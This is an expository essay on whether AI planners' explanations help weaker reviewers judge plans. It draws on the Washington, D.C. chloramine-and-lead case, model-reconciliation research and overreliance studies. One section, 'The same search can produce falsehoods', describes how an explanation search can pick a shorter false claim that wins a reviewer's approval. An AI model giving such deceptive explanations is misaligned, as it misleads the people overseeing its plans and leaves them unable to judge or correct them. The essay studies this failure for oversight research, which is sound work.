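# Whether planners' explanations of predicted consequences help weaker reviewers judge plans

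## What the planner is asked to state and how a reviewer's judgment is scored

An AI planner takes a goal and proposes a course of action, such as a schedule for building a factory or a new way of treating a city's drinking water. Before anyone acts on the plan, a reviewer accepts or rejects it. The reviewer may be a person or a weaker AI model, and usually knows less about the subject than the planner does. This makes review hard, because judging a plan requires predicting its consequences. Whatever a person or system uses to predict the consequences of an action is called a world model. A reviewer with a poor world model can approve a plan without foreseeing its consequences.

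One response is to require the planner to submit its plan with an explanation that gives some of its predictions. The planner states the effects it expects (what will change, by how much and for whom), the causal mechanisms that should produce them, and its uncertainties (how sure it is of each prediction and what could turn out differently). The reviewer can compare the effects with later measurements, check the mechanisms against prior knowledge, and use the uncertainties as hints about where to look before approving the plan.

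The idea belongs to a larger proposal, the open agency model, which Eric Drexler of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford set out in 2023. Much of the earlier writing on AI risk described a single powerful agent that forms its plans internally and then carries them out. Drexler proposed that some models generate competing plans, others criticise them, people choose a plan with the help of AI evaluations and explanations, and further systems carry it out in bounded steps with budgets and schedules. A single model could fill several of the AI roles under different prompts. For any of this to work, the planner has to write its plan in a form that others can read, and Drexler remarked that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. His outline does not specify what a good explanation contains, but one option is to state the plan's expected effects, mechanisms and uncertainties.

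The explanation is meant to change the reviewer's world model enough to improve the verdict. But it may only make the reviewer more likely to approve the plan, since user studies have found that explanations can make people accept AI advice more often, whether or not it is right.

### A change of disinfectant in Washington

Washington, D.C.'s 2000 decision about its drinking water involved no AI, but it is a useful case because the plan, the preparations and the outcome are all on the public record. The US Army Corps of Engineers' Washington Aqueduct treated the water, the District of Columbia Water and Sewer Authority (WASA) bought it and delivered it to homes, and a regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversaw both, according to *District of Columbia's Drinking Water* (2005), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Aqueduct corresponds to the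 planner, and WASA and EPA came closest to being its reviewers.

The Aqueduct had been disinfecting with chlorine. Chlorine reacts with organic matter in the water to form by-products, some of which may cause cancer. EPA was lowering the limit on these by-products from 100 parts per billion (ppb) to 80, as the Aqueduct's general manager, Thomas Jacobus, later told The Washington Times (2004). The plan was to replace free chlorine with chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, in the water leaving the treatment plants. An AI planner might have sent the reviewers the following explanation (the wording is invented).

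> Expected effects: Average levels of disinfection by-products will fall by almost half. The disinfectant will last longer in the mains and better protect storage tanks and dead-end pipes against bacterial regrowth.
>
> Causal mechanisms: Chloramine is less reactive than chlorine, so it forms fewer by-products. It is also more stable, so it persists longer on the way to distant taps.
>
> Uncertainties: Bacteria in the pipes may feed on the ammonia in chloramine, a process called nitrification, which can lower the water's pH and so increase corrosion. How often this will happen here is uncertain, but monitoring can detect it.

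Every sentence of this is accurate. EPA's 2004 web page *Changes in Lead Levels during Annual Switch to Free Chlorine* gives an estimated average drop in by-products of 47%. The statements about reactivity, stability and regrowth match the benefits listed in EPA's fact sheet *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water*, which also reports that the highest quarterly average of trihalomethanes, one regulated group of by-products, fell from 84 ppb in 1999 to 46 ppb in 2006. Nitrification was also a real concern, and the Aqueduct went back to free chlorine for some weeks each spring from 2002 to 2004 to deal with it.

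The explanation omits the fact that the chlorine had been keeping lead out of the water. EPA's *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water* (2007), the full study behind the fact sheet, reconstructs the chemistry. About 23,000 of the city's 120,000 service connections, the pipes that join a house to the main, were made of lead. In the mid-1990s the Aqueduct had raised its chlorine dose to control bacteria. This made the water so strongly oxidising that a crust of lead dioxide, which hardly dissolves, probably formed inside the lead pipes. On November 1, 2000, the Aqueduct switched to chloramine, a weaker oxidant. The crust then probably shifted towards other lead compounds, which dissolve more easily, especially when the pH is low or unsteady. The pH of Washington's water was both low and unsteady.

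Under US rules, a city exceeds the "action level" for lead when more than a tenth of its sampled taps are above 15 ppb. In Washington, the level that a tenth of samples exceeded rose from 12 ppb in the summer of 1999 to 36 ppb in the year from July 2000 and 75 ppb in the following year. According to GAO, WASA's tests had found elevated lead in more than 4,000 homes by the summer of 2003.

EPA blamed a combination of lead pipes, earlier high chlorine, low and fluctuating pH, and the switch to chloramine. It cautioned that other cities with lead plumbing would not necessarily see the same result from the same change. Still, when the Aqueduct returned to chlorine for five weeks in April and May 2004, lead levels in some closely sampled homes were up to ten times lower than under chloramine. Only a small set of houses was sampled, and EPA warned at the time against firm conclusions, but the drop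 is hard to explain if the disinfectant did not matter.

The invented explanation is also close to what the real planners considered. In *Thirsty for Results* (2004), the transcript of a House Committee on Government Reform hearing, Jacobus testified that the Aqueduct had considered corrosion through nitrification and a change in pH, but had not looked for a direct corrosive effect and had run no pipe-loop studies (trials in which the new water flows through lengths of test pipe). Benjamin Grumbles, then acting head of EPA's water office, added that monitoring for nitrification had found no sign of a corrosion problem. So the planners had identified a real risk, someone checked it and found no problem, and the lead rose through a different mechanism. Stating an uncertainty of this kind may even do harm, because a reviewer who sees it ruled out has some reason to think that corrosion has been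 dealt with.

"Nothing in the literature indicated it would happen," Jacobus told The Washington Times, and the standard understanding behind the federal lead rule was indeed based on a different kind of crust in the pipes. If he was right about the literature, the planners didn't know about the missing link themselves, so even a fully candid explanation would have left it out. A reviewer could check every sentence of that explanation and find nothing wrong. To find the gap, the reviewer would have to ask a question such as what else chlorine had been doing in the system, and would need some knowledge of the subject to think of it. EPA now advises utilities to do a corrosion study before they introduce chloramine.

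### Counting good and bad approvals

Scoring a reviewer requires someone to sort the plans into good and bad, and the Washington case shows that this can be difficult. The city kept using chloramine but added orthophosphate, a chemical that coats the pipes, throughout the system from August 2004, and lead then fell below the action level. Consultants had recommended a dose of such an inhibitor in 1998, in case the Aqueduct chose to use one. Chloramine was therefore a bad plan on its own but a decent one with orthophosphate, and a reviewer limited to yes or no could not have expressed that difference.

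The outcome also took years to become clear. WASA first reported a lead level of 8 ppb for the year from July 2000, well below the limit. In 2004, EPA found that WASA had left some samples out of the calculation and corrected the figure to 36 ppb. Anyone who scored the decision in 2001 would have marked it a success. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by using plans or questions whose correct verdict they know in advance.

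Suppose then that the labels are reliable and that 50 of 100 plans are good. A reviewer judges each plan once without an explanation and once with one. The numbers are made up to isolate the effect.

| | Good plans accepted | Good plans rejected | Bad plans accepted | Bad plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| With explanations | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

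Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is 60% in both rows. The reviewer accepts 30 good plans and rejects 30 bad ones without explanations, and accepts 40 good plans and rejects 20 bad ones with them. Overall acceptance rises from 50% to 70%. The reviewer accepts 80% of good plans with explanations, up from 60%, but the false acceptance rate, the share of bad plans accepted, rises by the same amount, from 40% to 60%. A researcher who looked only at the good plans would report that explanations helped.

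Discrimination is the reviewer's ability to accept good plans and reject bad ones, as distinct from accepting more of both. The simplest measure of it is the gap between the two acceptance rates, and that gap is 20 percentage points in each row. (Psychologists often prefer a measure called d′, which treats each verdict as a noisy signal compared with a threshold. On that measure discrimination improves slightly, from about 0.51 to 0.59, while the threshold for saying yes drops a good deal. The choice of measure matters at the margin, but the main change on either is that the reviewer has become more lenient.)

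Whether leniency does damage depends on what the mistakes cost. Let accepting a bad plan cost 5 and rejecting a good one cost 1, which seems a mild ratio for something like lead in drinking water. Then

loss = 5 × (bad plans accepted) + 1 × (good plans rejected).

Without explanations, the loss is 5 × 20 + 20 = 120. With them, it is 5 × 30 + 10 = 160, a third more at the same accuracy. With these weights, explanations reduce the loss only if they lead reviewers to approve more than five additional good plans for every additional bad one, and here reviewers approve only one. If rejecting a good plan were instead weighted five times as heavily as approving a bad one, the same explanations would cut the loss from 120 to 80.

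Rejecting all 100 plans would give a total penalty of 50, lower than in either row. When half the plans are bad and approving a bad plan is penalized much more than rejecting a good one, a reviewer this weak should not approve any. To do better than rejecting everything while approving 40 good plans, the reviewer would have to approve fewer than 8 bad ones. An explanation would have to produce that kind of improvement, which a general rise in approvals cannot do.

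The mix of good and bad plans can also make an experiment misleading. If 90 of the 100 plans are good and the reviewer's acceptance rates stay as they are in the table, explanations raise accuracy from 60% to 76% and reduce the loss from 56 to 48, although the gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad plans is still 20 points. If only 10 plans are good, explanations lower accuracy from 60% to 44%. An experimenter who pairs explanations with mostly correct AI output can therefore report a gain in accuracy that comes entirely from reviewers accepting more plans, so the false acceptance rate needs to be reported separately.

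The corresponding behaviour is called overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition, which is adopting a system's output when it is wrong or delegating to the system when delegation is undesirable. In the table, the wrong outputs are the bad plans, and the reviewer approves 20 of them without explanations and 30 with them. Underreliance, the opposite failure, falls from 20 rejected good plans to 10, so the total number of mistakes stays the same. These counts cannot distinguish a reviewer who deferred to the planner from one who thought the plan through and reached the same wrong answer. Comparing the two rows helps with this, because it isolates the ten additional approvals of bad plans that the explanations caused.

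Many studies also ask people how much they trust the system, but their answers can't replace any of these measures. Ibrahim and colleagues describe trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things of someone or something. Reliance is an action, and the two are not linearly related. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so a reviewer with a long queue may approve a plan despite distrusting the planner. A trust rating also doesn't show which plans were good. A reviewer who reports trust of six out of seven may have accepted 40 good plans and 5 bad ones, or 40 good and 30 bad.

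## How an explanation can transfer part of a world model

To improve discrimination, an explanation has to give the reviewer information that distinguishes good plans from bad ones. The best argument that a planner can provide this information is that very little may be needed. A planner's world model can be far too large to hand over, but a single plan rarely depends on all of it, and the reviewer already knows a good deal. The explanation only has to supply the facts that the plan depends on and the reviewer doesn't know, and there may be only two or three of these.

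Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, has to tuck in the arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Its planner proposes four steps for moving a block: pick up the block, tuck the arm, drive, and put the block down. A supervisor who doesn't know about the balance problem will see tucking as a waste of time and may order the robot to skip it. The planner can prevent this by explaining that driving requires a tucked arm. The supervisor can then work out unaided that the plan would fail if the robot skipped that step, even without knowing how the motors or route-finding work.

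Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, used this robot to introduce model reconciliation, which means explaining a plan by changing the listener's model until the plan is the best one in it. Earlier systems had mostly justified a plan in terms of the planner's own model. That suits an engineer debugging the planner, but other listeners may have a quite different model of the task and need to be told how it differs from the planner's.

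### Explanations as edits to a model

The method uses the standard notation of automated planning. A model M lists facts that can be true or false, the facts that hold at the start, the facts that make up the goal, and the available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must already be true), add effects (facts it makes true) and delete effects (facts it makes false). The cost of a plan π in the model, C(π, M), is the sum of its actions' costs if the plan reaches the goal, and infinity if it doesn't. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal, and π is optimal in M when C(π, M) = C*(M).

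Let P be the planner's model, R the reviewer's, and π a plan that is optimal in P. An explanation is a set E of edits to R. It is complete when

C(π, R + E) = C*(R + E),

which means that the reviewer, after making the edits, can't find a cheaper plan that works. Each edit either adds to R one item that P contains or removes from R one item that P lacks. An item can be a precondition, an effect, a cost, a starting fact or a part of the goal. The edits therefore only ever move R towards P.

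The program finds the edits by search. It writes both models as lists of items, such as "driving has precondition arm-tucked", and compares the lists. Starting from R, it tries single edits and computes an optimal plan in each resulting model. If π is equally good in one of them, the search stops. Otherwise the program tries sets of two edits, then three, and so on. Because the algorithm, a standard search method called A*, tries smaller sets before larger ones, the first complete explanation it finds is also a shortest one. To save time, the program begins with edits that concern actions in π or in the plan that the reviewer would currently prefer.

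The search can still be slow. Ten differences between the models allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of edits, and testing each one means solving a planning problem. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 with five, 600 with seven and nearly two hours with ten.

Chakraborti and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation, which differ in length and in how well they hold up when the reviewer learns more.

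| Explanation | Contents | Edits for the Fetch plan | Can other facts in the planner's model overturn it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full patch | Every difference between the two models | 3 | No |
| Plan patch | Every difference that concerns an action in the plan | 3 | In general, yes |
| Minimally complete | The fewest edits that make the plan optimal for the reviewer | 1 | Yes |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest edits that make the plan optimal and keep it optimal whatever else the reviewer learns from the planner's model | 2 | No |

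The plan patch is quick to compute but may be incomplete, because the reviewer's mistake can concern an action outside the plan. A reviewer who wrongly believes a shortcut exists will keep preferring it, however much the planner says about the steps it chose.

The robot example shows how later facts can overturn a minimally complete explanation. The two models differ in three items: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The minimally complete explanation contains only the first. Suppose the supervisor later reads in a manual that driving requires a lowered torso. Since she doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it, she will wrongly conclude that the plan is missing a step.

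The minimally monotonic explanation consists of the other two items, and it remains valid whatever else she learns from the planner's model. It lets her judge the planner's plan correctly, but she still doesn't know that driving requires a tucked arm. If someone proposes that the robot lower its torso, leave its arm out and drive, that plan will look just as good to her, even though it could topple the robot.

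The number of facts an explanation needs varies by domain. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences each, the minimally complete explanation had two or three edits and the monotonic one had three to five. In four rover problems, also with ten differences, one or two edits were enough by either standard. In four logistics problems, the models differed in only five items, but even the shortest complete explanation needed four or five of them. The researchers also made the "human" models by deleting preconditions and effects at random. Random gaps will often be irrelevant to the plan, whereas a real reviewer's gaps may cluster in the difficult parts of the subject, which could be the parts the plan depends on. The results show that a few facts can be enough, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens with human reviewers.

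### A missing effect in the water plan

The same notation can describe a simplified version of Washington's change of disinfectant. Suppose that this is the planner's model:

```
Start:  lead-low
Goal:   byproducts-low, lead-low

switch-to-chloramine   cost 1   adds byproducts-low   deletes lead-low
add-orthophosphate     cost 1   adds lead-low
```

The reviewer's model is the same except that it lacks "deletes lead-low". The planner proposes to switch to chloramine and then add orthophosphate, the corrosion inhibitor that the city did eventually use. This plan costs 2. In the reviewer's model, switching alone reaches the goal at a cost of 1, so the inhibitor looks like a waste of money. The explanation is a single edit:

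E = { switch-to-chloramine deletes lead-low }

After this edit, switching alone no longer reaches the goal, so its cost is infinite. The planner's plan now has the lowest cost of any plan that works, with C(π, R + E) = C*(R + E) = 2. The reviewer can also reject a proposal to switch without the inhibitor, which would have looked fine before, so this one fact helps the reviewer tell a good plan from a bad one.

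In 2000, though, the planners did not know about this effect. If the planner's model also lacks it, the best plan in that model is to switch to chloramine and do nothing else. The planner's and reviewer's models then agree, so the plan is optimal in both and the shortest complete explanation is empty. The full patch is also empty, so giving the reviewer the planner's entire world model would not have helped. A monotonic explanation does not protect against this kind of surprise either, because its guarantee covers only facts in the planner's model.

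The problem is worse when the reviewer knows more than the planner. Suppose the reviewer is a corrosion chemist whose model includes chloramine's effect on lead. The planner's plan fails in that model, and the only available edit that would make it succeed is to remove the effect, because P lacks it. The planner would then tell the chemist that chloramine does not affect lead levels, and this explanation would be complete by the formal definition.

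Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a better outcome, in which the listener disputes the explanation and the planner's model changes instead. A confident chemist would probably dispute it, and the explanation would have been useful because it revealed the disagreement. But this depends on a reviewer who already knows the relevant fact and trusts it over the planner's word, and a weaker reviewer has less reason to dispute the explanation.

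The planner must also know what the reviewer doesn't know. If it wrongly assumes that the reviewer has heard about chloramine and lead, it will leave out the fact the reviewer needs, and the reviewer will strike the inhibitor from the plan. The 2017 method takes the reviewer's model as given. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes later versions that work with a set of possible reviewer models, or that estimate the reviewer's model from the alternative plan the reviewer proposes.

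The method also assumes that a reviewer given the right facts will find the best plan. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, concede that it treats the listener as a perfectly rational decision-maker, which he or she may not be. The reviewer in the water example has only two actions to consider. With hundreds of actions, a reviewer could have every relevant fact and still not see that a seemingly better plan fails. Some later methods therefore explain the plan in a simplified model, or point out an intermediate goal that the reviewer's preferred alternative can't reach.

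### What happened when people used these explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the approach in a mock search-and-rescue operation, reported in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, an empirical follow-up to an earlier paper with the same main title. A robot is inside a damaged building and a human commander is outside with an old map. Rubble has closed some routes and others may have opened, so a sensible path can look absurd to the commander. An explanation is a list of corrections to the map.

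In the first of two experiments, participants took the robot's part and explained 12 plans by marking up the commander's map. The researchers told all of them to make sure the plan would look workable and optimal. The 12 people given no other instruction mostly listed every difference between the maps. Another 10, who were also asked to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People can therefore produce this kind of explanation without an algorithm, at least on a small map. Many in the first group doubted that map corrections were sufficient and added written comments. Some participants compared the plan's cost with that of the alternatives, a comparison that readers given only a list of corrections would have to make themselves.

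In the second experiment, which comes closer to plan review, 27 participants played the commander on 12 maps and had to say whether the robot's plan was optimal or only workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, lost 5 for requesting an explanation, and lost nothing for passing. Participants who asked about one of the robot's optimal plans received a full patch, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation, chosen at random. According to the researchers, participants who had asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice".

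This result is less impressive than it sounds because the correct answer after a full patch or a minimally complete explanation was always "optimal", so someone who said "optimal" every time would have made no mistakes. The researchers had warned participants that they would lose 400 points for accepting an unworkable plan, but never showed them one, so the experiment can't measure how often people accept plans that would fail. The analysis covered only people who had asked for an explanation, and did not compare their verdicts with verdicts made without one.

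The plan patches provide better evidence. On four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers), the patch corrected enough of the map to show that the plan would work, but not that it was the best available. Participants generally answered "workable" in these cases, so they were checking the plan against the corrected map and not just approving whatever came with an explanation. The plan was in fact the robot's best one, so the answer that fit the corrected map was wrong for the actual building.

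The study also shows roughly how much worse a robot's plans can be when it avoids explanations. A robot can avoid explaining itself by choosing plans that already look best on the commander's old map. Those plans had an average cost of 16 in the robot's own model, while its optimal plans averaged 5.5 and required about 2.5 map corrections. The two groups of plans did not come from identical sets of maps, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it supports the original argument that a few facts can let a reviewer accept much better plans than they could recognise alone.

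Even when a plan was already the best on their own map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the mental effort of checking a route. Most participants also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study. The robot never proposed a plan that would fail, so the extra trust could not lead them to accept a failing plan.

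### Plans that depend on quantities

True-or-false facts describe many plans poorly. In Washington, the amount of lead that dissolved depended on the water's pH and how much it varied, which "deletes lead-low" omits. Sarwar's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, extends model reconciliation to systems that combine discrete steps with continuous quantities such as battery charge or the level of water in a tank. Unlike in the original method, the planner explains to a person who believes a plan can reach the goal why none can.

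In the thesis's main example, a warehouse robot starts with 10 units of charge and has to carry a box to a cell at least six moves away. The person thinks each cell uses 2 units, so the robot must stop at a charging station. The program takes one of the person's possible routes and first checks it against the planner's floor plan, ignoring the battery. If the route runs through a blocked cell, the program reports the obstacle and removes that link from the person's model. If the route is clear, the program turns its conditions on position, time and charge into linear equations and inequalities. Some cells have oil on the floor, where the robot uses 4 units instead of 2, and a route across them drains the battery before the robot reaches the charger. In that case the program looks for an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that can't all hold together but could if any one of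 them were dropped. From this set, the person can see which part of the route makes it impossible. The program then checks other routes in the same way until the person's model contains no plan that seems to work.

For a plan reviewer, this adds a way to answer "why not do the cheaper thing?" when the answer depends on amounts. A water planner could state the pH at which the plan without an inhibitor breaches the lead limit, and a reviewer could compare that figure with measurements. Explaining why a single route fails took 0.2 seconds on average, while going through all the routes took about 23 minutes. The evaluation tested only computation, on a warehouse and a water-level system, so it provides no evidence that people judge plans better with these explanations. Sarwar notes that work of this kind usually assumes the AI system has a correct and complete model, and Sarwar assumes this too.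 That assumption is reasonable for a warehouse that someone has mapped, but much less so for the chemistry of a city's old pipes.

### Agreement without side effects

A minimal explanation leaves out whatever the reviewer doesn't need in order to agree. This is often sensible. Doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, as Chakraborti and colleagues point out, and schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. But "need" is defined narrowly here. A fact counts only if it affects whether the plan reaches the goal, or whether a more efficient plan would.

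Suppose that adding orthophosphate also raises the level of phosphorus in the city's sewage, and that the planner's model includes this effect. Phosphorus is not part of the goal and no other action depends on it, so the plan is optimal whether or not the reviewer knows about the effect. The minimally complete explanation will leave it out. The minimally monotonic explanation will too, because learning about the effect later would not make the plan less optimal in the formal sense, even if the reviewer objected to it. The full patch would include the effect, and so would the plan patch, since adding orthophosphate is part of the plan. A reviewer who worries about side effects might therefore learn more from a plan patch than from either minimal explanation, even though the plan patch offers no formal guarantee.

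Now suppose the reviewer's goal includes keeping phosphorus low, the planner's does not, and the reviewer does not know that orthophosphate raises it. Telling the reviewer about lead is still enough to make the plan look optimal, but if the reviewer also learned about phosphorus, the plan would fail by the reviewer's own standard. The minimally complete explanation therefore omits the fact that would have led the reviewer to reject the plan.

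The monotonic explanation must still hold after the reviewer learns that fact, so it contains the effect on lead plus an edit that removes low phosphorus from the reviewer's goal. An alert reviewer would at least notice that the planner was ignoring phosphorus. But the procedure treats the reviewer's requirement as an error to correct. This is reasonable for a rescue robot whose commander has misunderstood the mission, but not when the reviewer's job is to decide whether the plan meets the city's needs, because then the reviewer's goal is the standard and the planner's may be wrong.

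One remedy is to put more into the planner's goal, such as limits on phosphorus and anything else people care about. The search would then take side effects on those things into account. But someone would have to think of those things beforehand, and the planner's world model would have to include which actions affect them.

### The same search can produce falsehoods

So far, every edit has had to agree with the planner's model. Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) noted that without this rule, a planner could give explanations it knows are false. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) gives an example. After an earthquake, a rescuer takes a long detour through a building because rubble blocks the direct way in several places. A teammate with the old floor plan asks why. Mentioning only one pile of rubble isn't enough, because the teammate would still see a shorter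 way around it, so a true explanation has to list them all. A much shorter, false explanation is that the door on the left is blocked. That single edit makes the detour the best route on the teammate's map.

The rule about truth restricts which edits the search may use, so dropping it only adds options. The shortest explanation therefore cannot get longer, and a search for it will choose a falsehood whenever one is shorter than every true explanation. The completeness test doesn't prevent this, because it checks only whether the plan is optimal in the edited model. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues credit two further papers by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, including *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), with showing how relaxing the rule can "hijack" model reconciliation.

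The survey describes a related danger in methods that have no explicit model of the listener and instead learn which information makes people find a plan's steps understandable. Such a system may end up giving explanations that satisfy people whether or not they are true, even if no one intends to deceive.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati also asked 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk what they thought of such behaviour. Some imagined working with a human teammate, some imagined working with a robot, and some judged how a robot treated a human. Respondents tended to approve of the false explanation about the door, including about 60% of those who imagined misleading a robot. Once respondents heard that the teammate would probably find out, approval persisted only in the group with a robot teammate. They were judging an imagined rescue in which the lie helped the team, and the survey did not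 measure how often a reviewer would detect such a lie.

Detection could be hard even in the small water example. A truthful planner with a gap in its model would tell the corrosion chemist that "chloramine has no effect on lead," and a planner that knew about the lead and wanted approval anyway could use the same words.

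## What an explanation can add and what it costs to check

An honest planner and a dishonest one can give the same explanation, so its value depends only on what the reviewer can do with it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) measure that value by how much an explanation improves decisions.

Guo and colleagues start from a decision task, which consists of possible actions, possible states of the world, a score for taking each action in each state, and the probability of each state. In plan review, the actions are accepting and rejecting, and the states are that the plan is good or bad. R(V) is the average score of an ideal reader who sees the information V, knows how often every combination of information and state occurs, and always takes the action with the highest expected score. R(∅) is the ideal reader's score with no information about the individual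 case. They then define three values using X, the features of the case, and A, the decisions people make without the explanation.

| Value of explanation | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(∅) | The most that anyone could gain by making full use of the case's features |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(A) | The part of that gain that people's own decisions don't already capture |
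| Behavioral | People's average score with the explanation, minus their score without it | What the explanation does in practice |

These values can differ widely, as they do for the invented reviewer who judged 100 plans, half of them good. As before, the reviewer loses 5 for accepting a bad plan and 1 for rejecting a good one. Suppose the documents contain enough to settle every case. An ideal reader would lose 50 without them, by rejecting every plan, and nothing with them, so the theoretic value is 50. The human-complementary value is also 50, because the reviewer's unaided verdicts wouldn't help the ideal reader. Of the 50 plans the reviewer accepted, 20 were bad, so the ideal reader would still lose less by rejecting them all. But the reviewer's actual loss rose from 120 to 160 with explanations, so the behavioral value is −40.

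The theoretic value is the same for every explanation, good or bad. Guo and colleagues intend this so that a researcher can find out before running a study whether the task leaves any room for improvement.

### Why an ideal reader gains nothing

Let Y be the AI's prediction and Z an explanation that a program computes from X and Y. Proposition 1 of the paper is that

R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y).

An ideal reader who has the case's features and the prediction does no better with the explanation than without it. The features and prediction together determine the explanation, so the reader could have worked it out in advance. Seeing it leaves the probabilities of the states unchanged, so the best action and its expected score don't change either. Guo and colleagues derive this from a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, which shows that processing a signal can never make it more useful for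 a decision. By the same reasoning, even the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who has everything the AI had.

Explanations sometimes help people, which means that people don't extract everything from the features on their own. How much they miss varies by task. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two older experiments in which people classified texts with an AI's help. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and their unaided answers captured only about a fifth of the attainable gain. Highlighting the words that weighed most in the AI's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words the AI used. In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, which most people can do well without help. Explanations there changed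 accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

Maths problems show the same dependence on what the reader can already do. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing*, had 19 undergraduates judge whether an AI's answers to competition-style problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's reasoning, a difference of about four verdicts in 152. Three small language models, made to give a verdict at once, went from 55.0% to 84.8%. But the same models scored 85.0% without the AI's reasoning if they could first work through the problem, so the reasoning mostly saved them the trouble of doing their own. (The jump from 55% also flatters the explanations, because Zhu and colleagues had chosen the problems so that instant verdicts would be wrong on half of them.)

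### A reviewer who lacks the planner's knowledge

Plan review departs from the proposition in two ways. First, the planner may have facts that the reviewer has never seen, such as a survey of a city's pipes. No one could work out the survey's results from what the reviewer already knows, so even an ideal reader could learn from an explanation that reports them.

Real reviewers also differ from the ideal reader in general knowledge. The ideal reader in Proposition 1 has, in effect, a perfect world model, so it knows how often each kind of plan succeeds in each kind of situation. In the Washington case, it would know what happens to old lead pipes when chloramine replaces chlorine. A real reviewer's knowledge has gaps, and an explanation that fills one can help a great deal.

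An explanation doesn't help a reviewer who has no reason to believe it. Guo and colleagues describe an "uninformed" agent who doesn't know how the features or the AI's predictions relate to the truth. This agent can't appraise an explanation and has no grounds for changing a decision because of it. To help, the explanation would have to give the answer directly, for example as a probability that the prediction is correct, and the agent would have to accept that number without checking it.

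Most reviewers know a little more than this, and an example shows how much they need to know. Suppose half of a planner's proposals are good, and an explanation includes the claim that chloramine has no effect on lead. With the costs used above, accepting is the better choice only if the plan has more than a 5 in 6 chance of being good. If the planner makes this claim for 90% of its good plans and 60% of its bad ones, the claim raises the chance from 50% to 60%. To reach 5 in 6, the claim would have to be five times as common among good plans as among bad ones. The Washington planners were unaware of the effect and would have made the claim whether or not their plan was good, so it should not have changed the reviewer's opinion. Testing the claim can make it more informative, because if false claims usually fail the test, a claim that passes will be much more common among good plans.

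Some findings from studies of classifier explanations apply to plan review better than others. In many of these studies, the person and the AI look at the same text or table, and the explanation points to parts of it. If such explanations don't help, that is only weak evidence that an explanation containing a fact new to the reviewer wouldn't help. The finding that explanations make people accept wrong answers probably applies better, since it requires only that readers take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Reviewers who can't compare the explanation with the case are, if anything, easier to mislead.

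### When checking is cheaper than solving

Whether reviewers test a claim depends partly on how much work the test takes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that this explains why most earlier experiments had found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Checking the explanation in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task, so participants gained little by checking and often just accepted the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues considered this a reasonable choice, whereas some researchers had attributed the results to biases in human thinking. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, explanations should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, or when a correct answer pays more.

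The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. The explanation was the AI's route, either drawn on the maze or written beside it as a list of moves. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

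| What the researchers compared | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn route or no explanation | 340 | No clear difference in small and medium mazes; less overreliance with the route in large ones (1.74, interval 0.89 to 2.76) |
| Drawn route or written moves | 340, half of them from the first experiment | Less overreliance with the drawn route in medium mazes (1.63, interval 0.56 to 2.78) and large ones (1.63, interval 0.69 to 2.57) |
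| Several ways of showing the route, one with everything after an illegal step in blue | 286, of whom 31 were new | No overreliance at all with the blue marking |
| 50 cents or 1 cent for each correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance at 50 cents (0.93, interval 0.41 to 1.46) |
| How many of 100 credits people would give up to have the explanation | 76 | About 17 more credits in medium mazes than in small ones, and 19 more for drawn routes than for written moves |

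The figures for overreliance are reductions on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, with 95% credible intervals. They aren't percentage points.

These results fit the account well. A written list of moves contains the same information as a drawn route, yet it did no better than no explanation, apparently because following it square by square was too much work. The drawn route also raised accuracy in the large mazes, so participants weren't simply rejecting more suggestions. The finding that overreliance disappeared completely is less certain, because only 15 people saw the blue marking and each received just three wrong suggestions.

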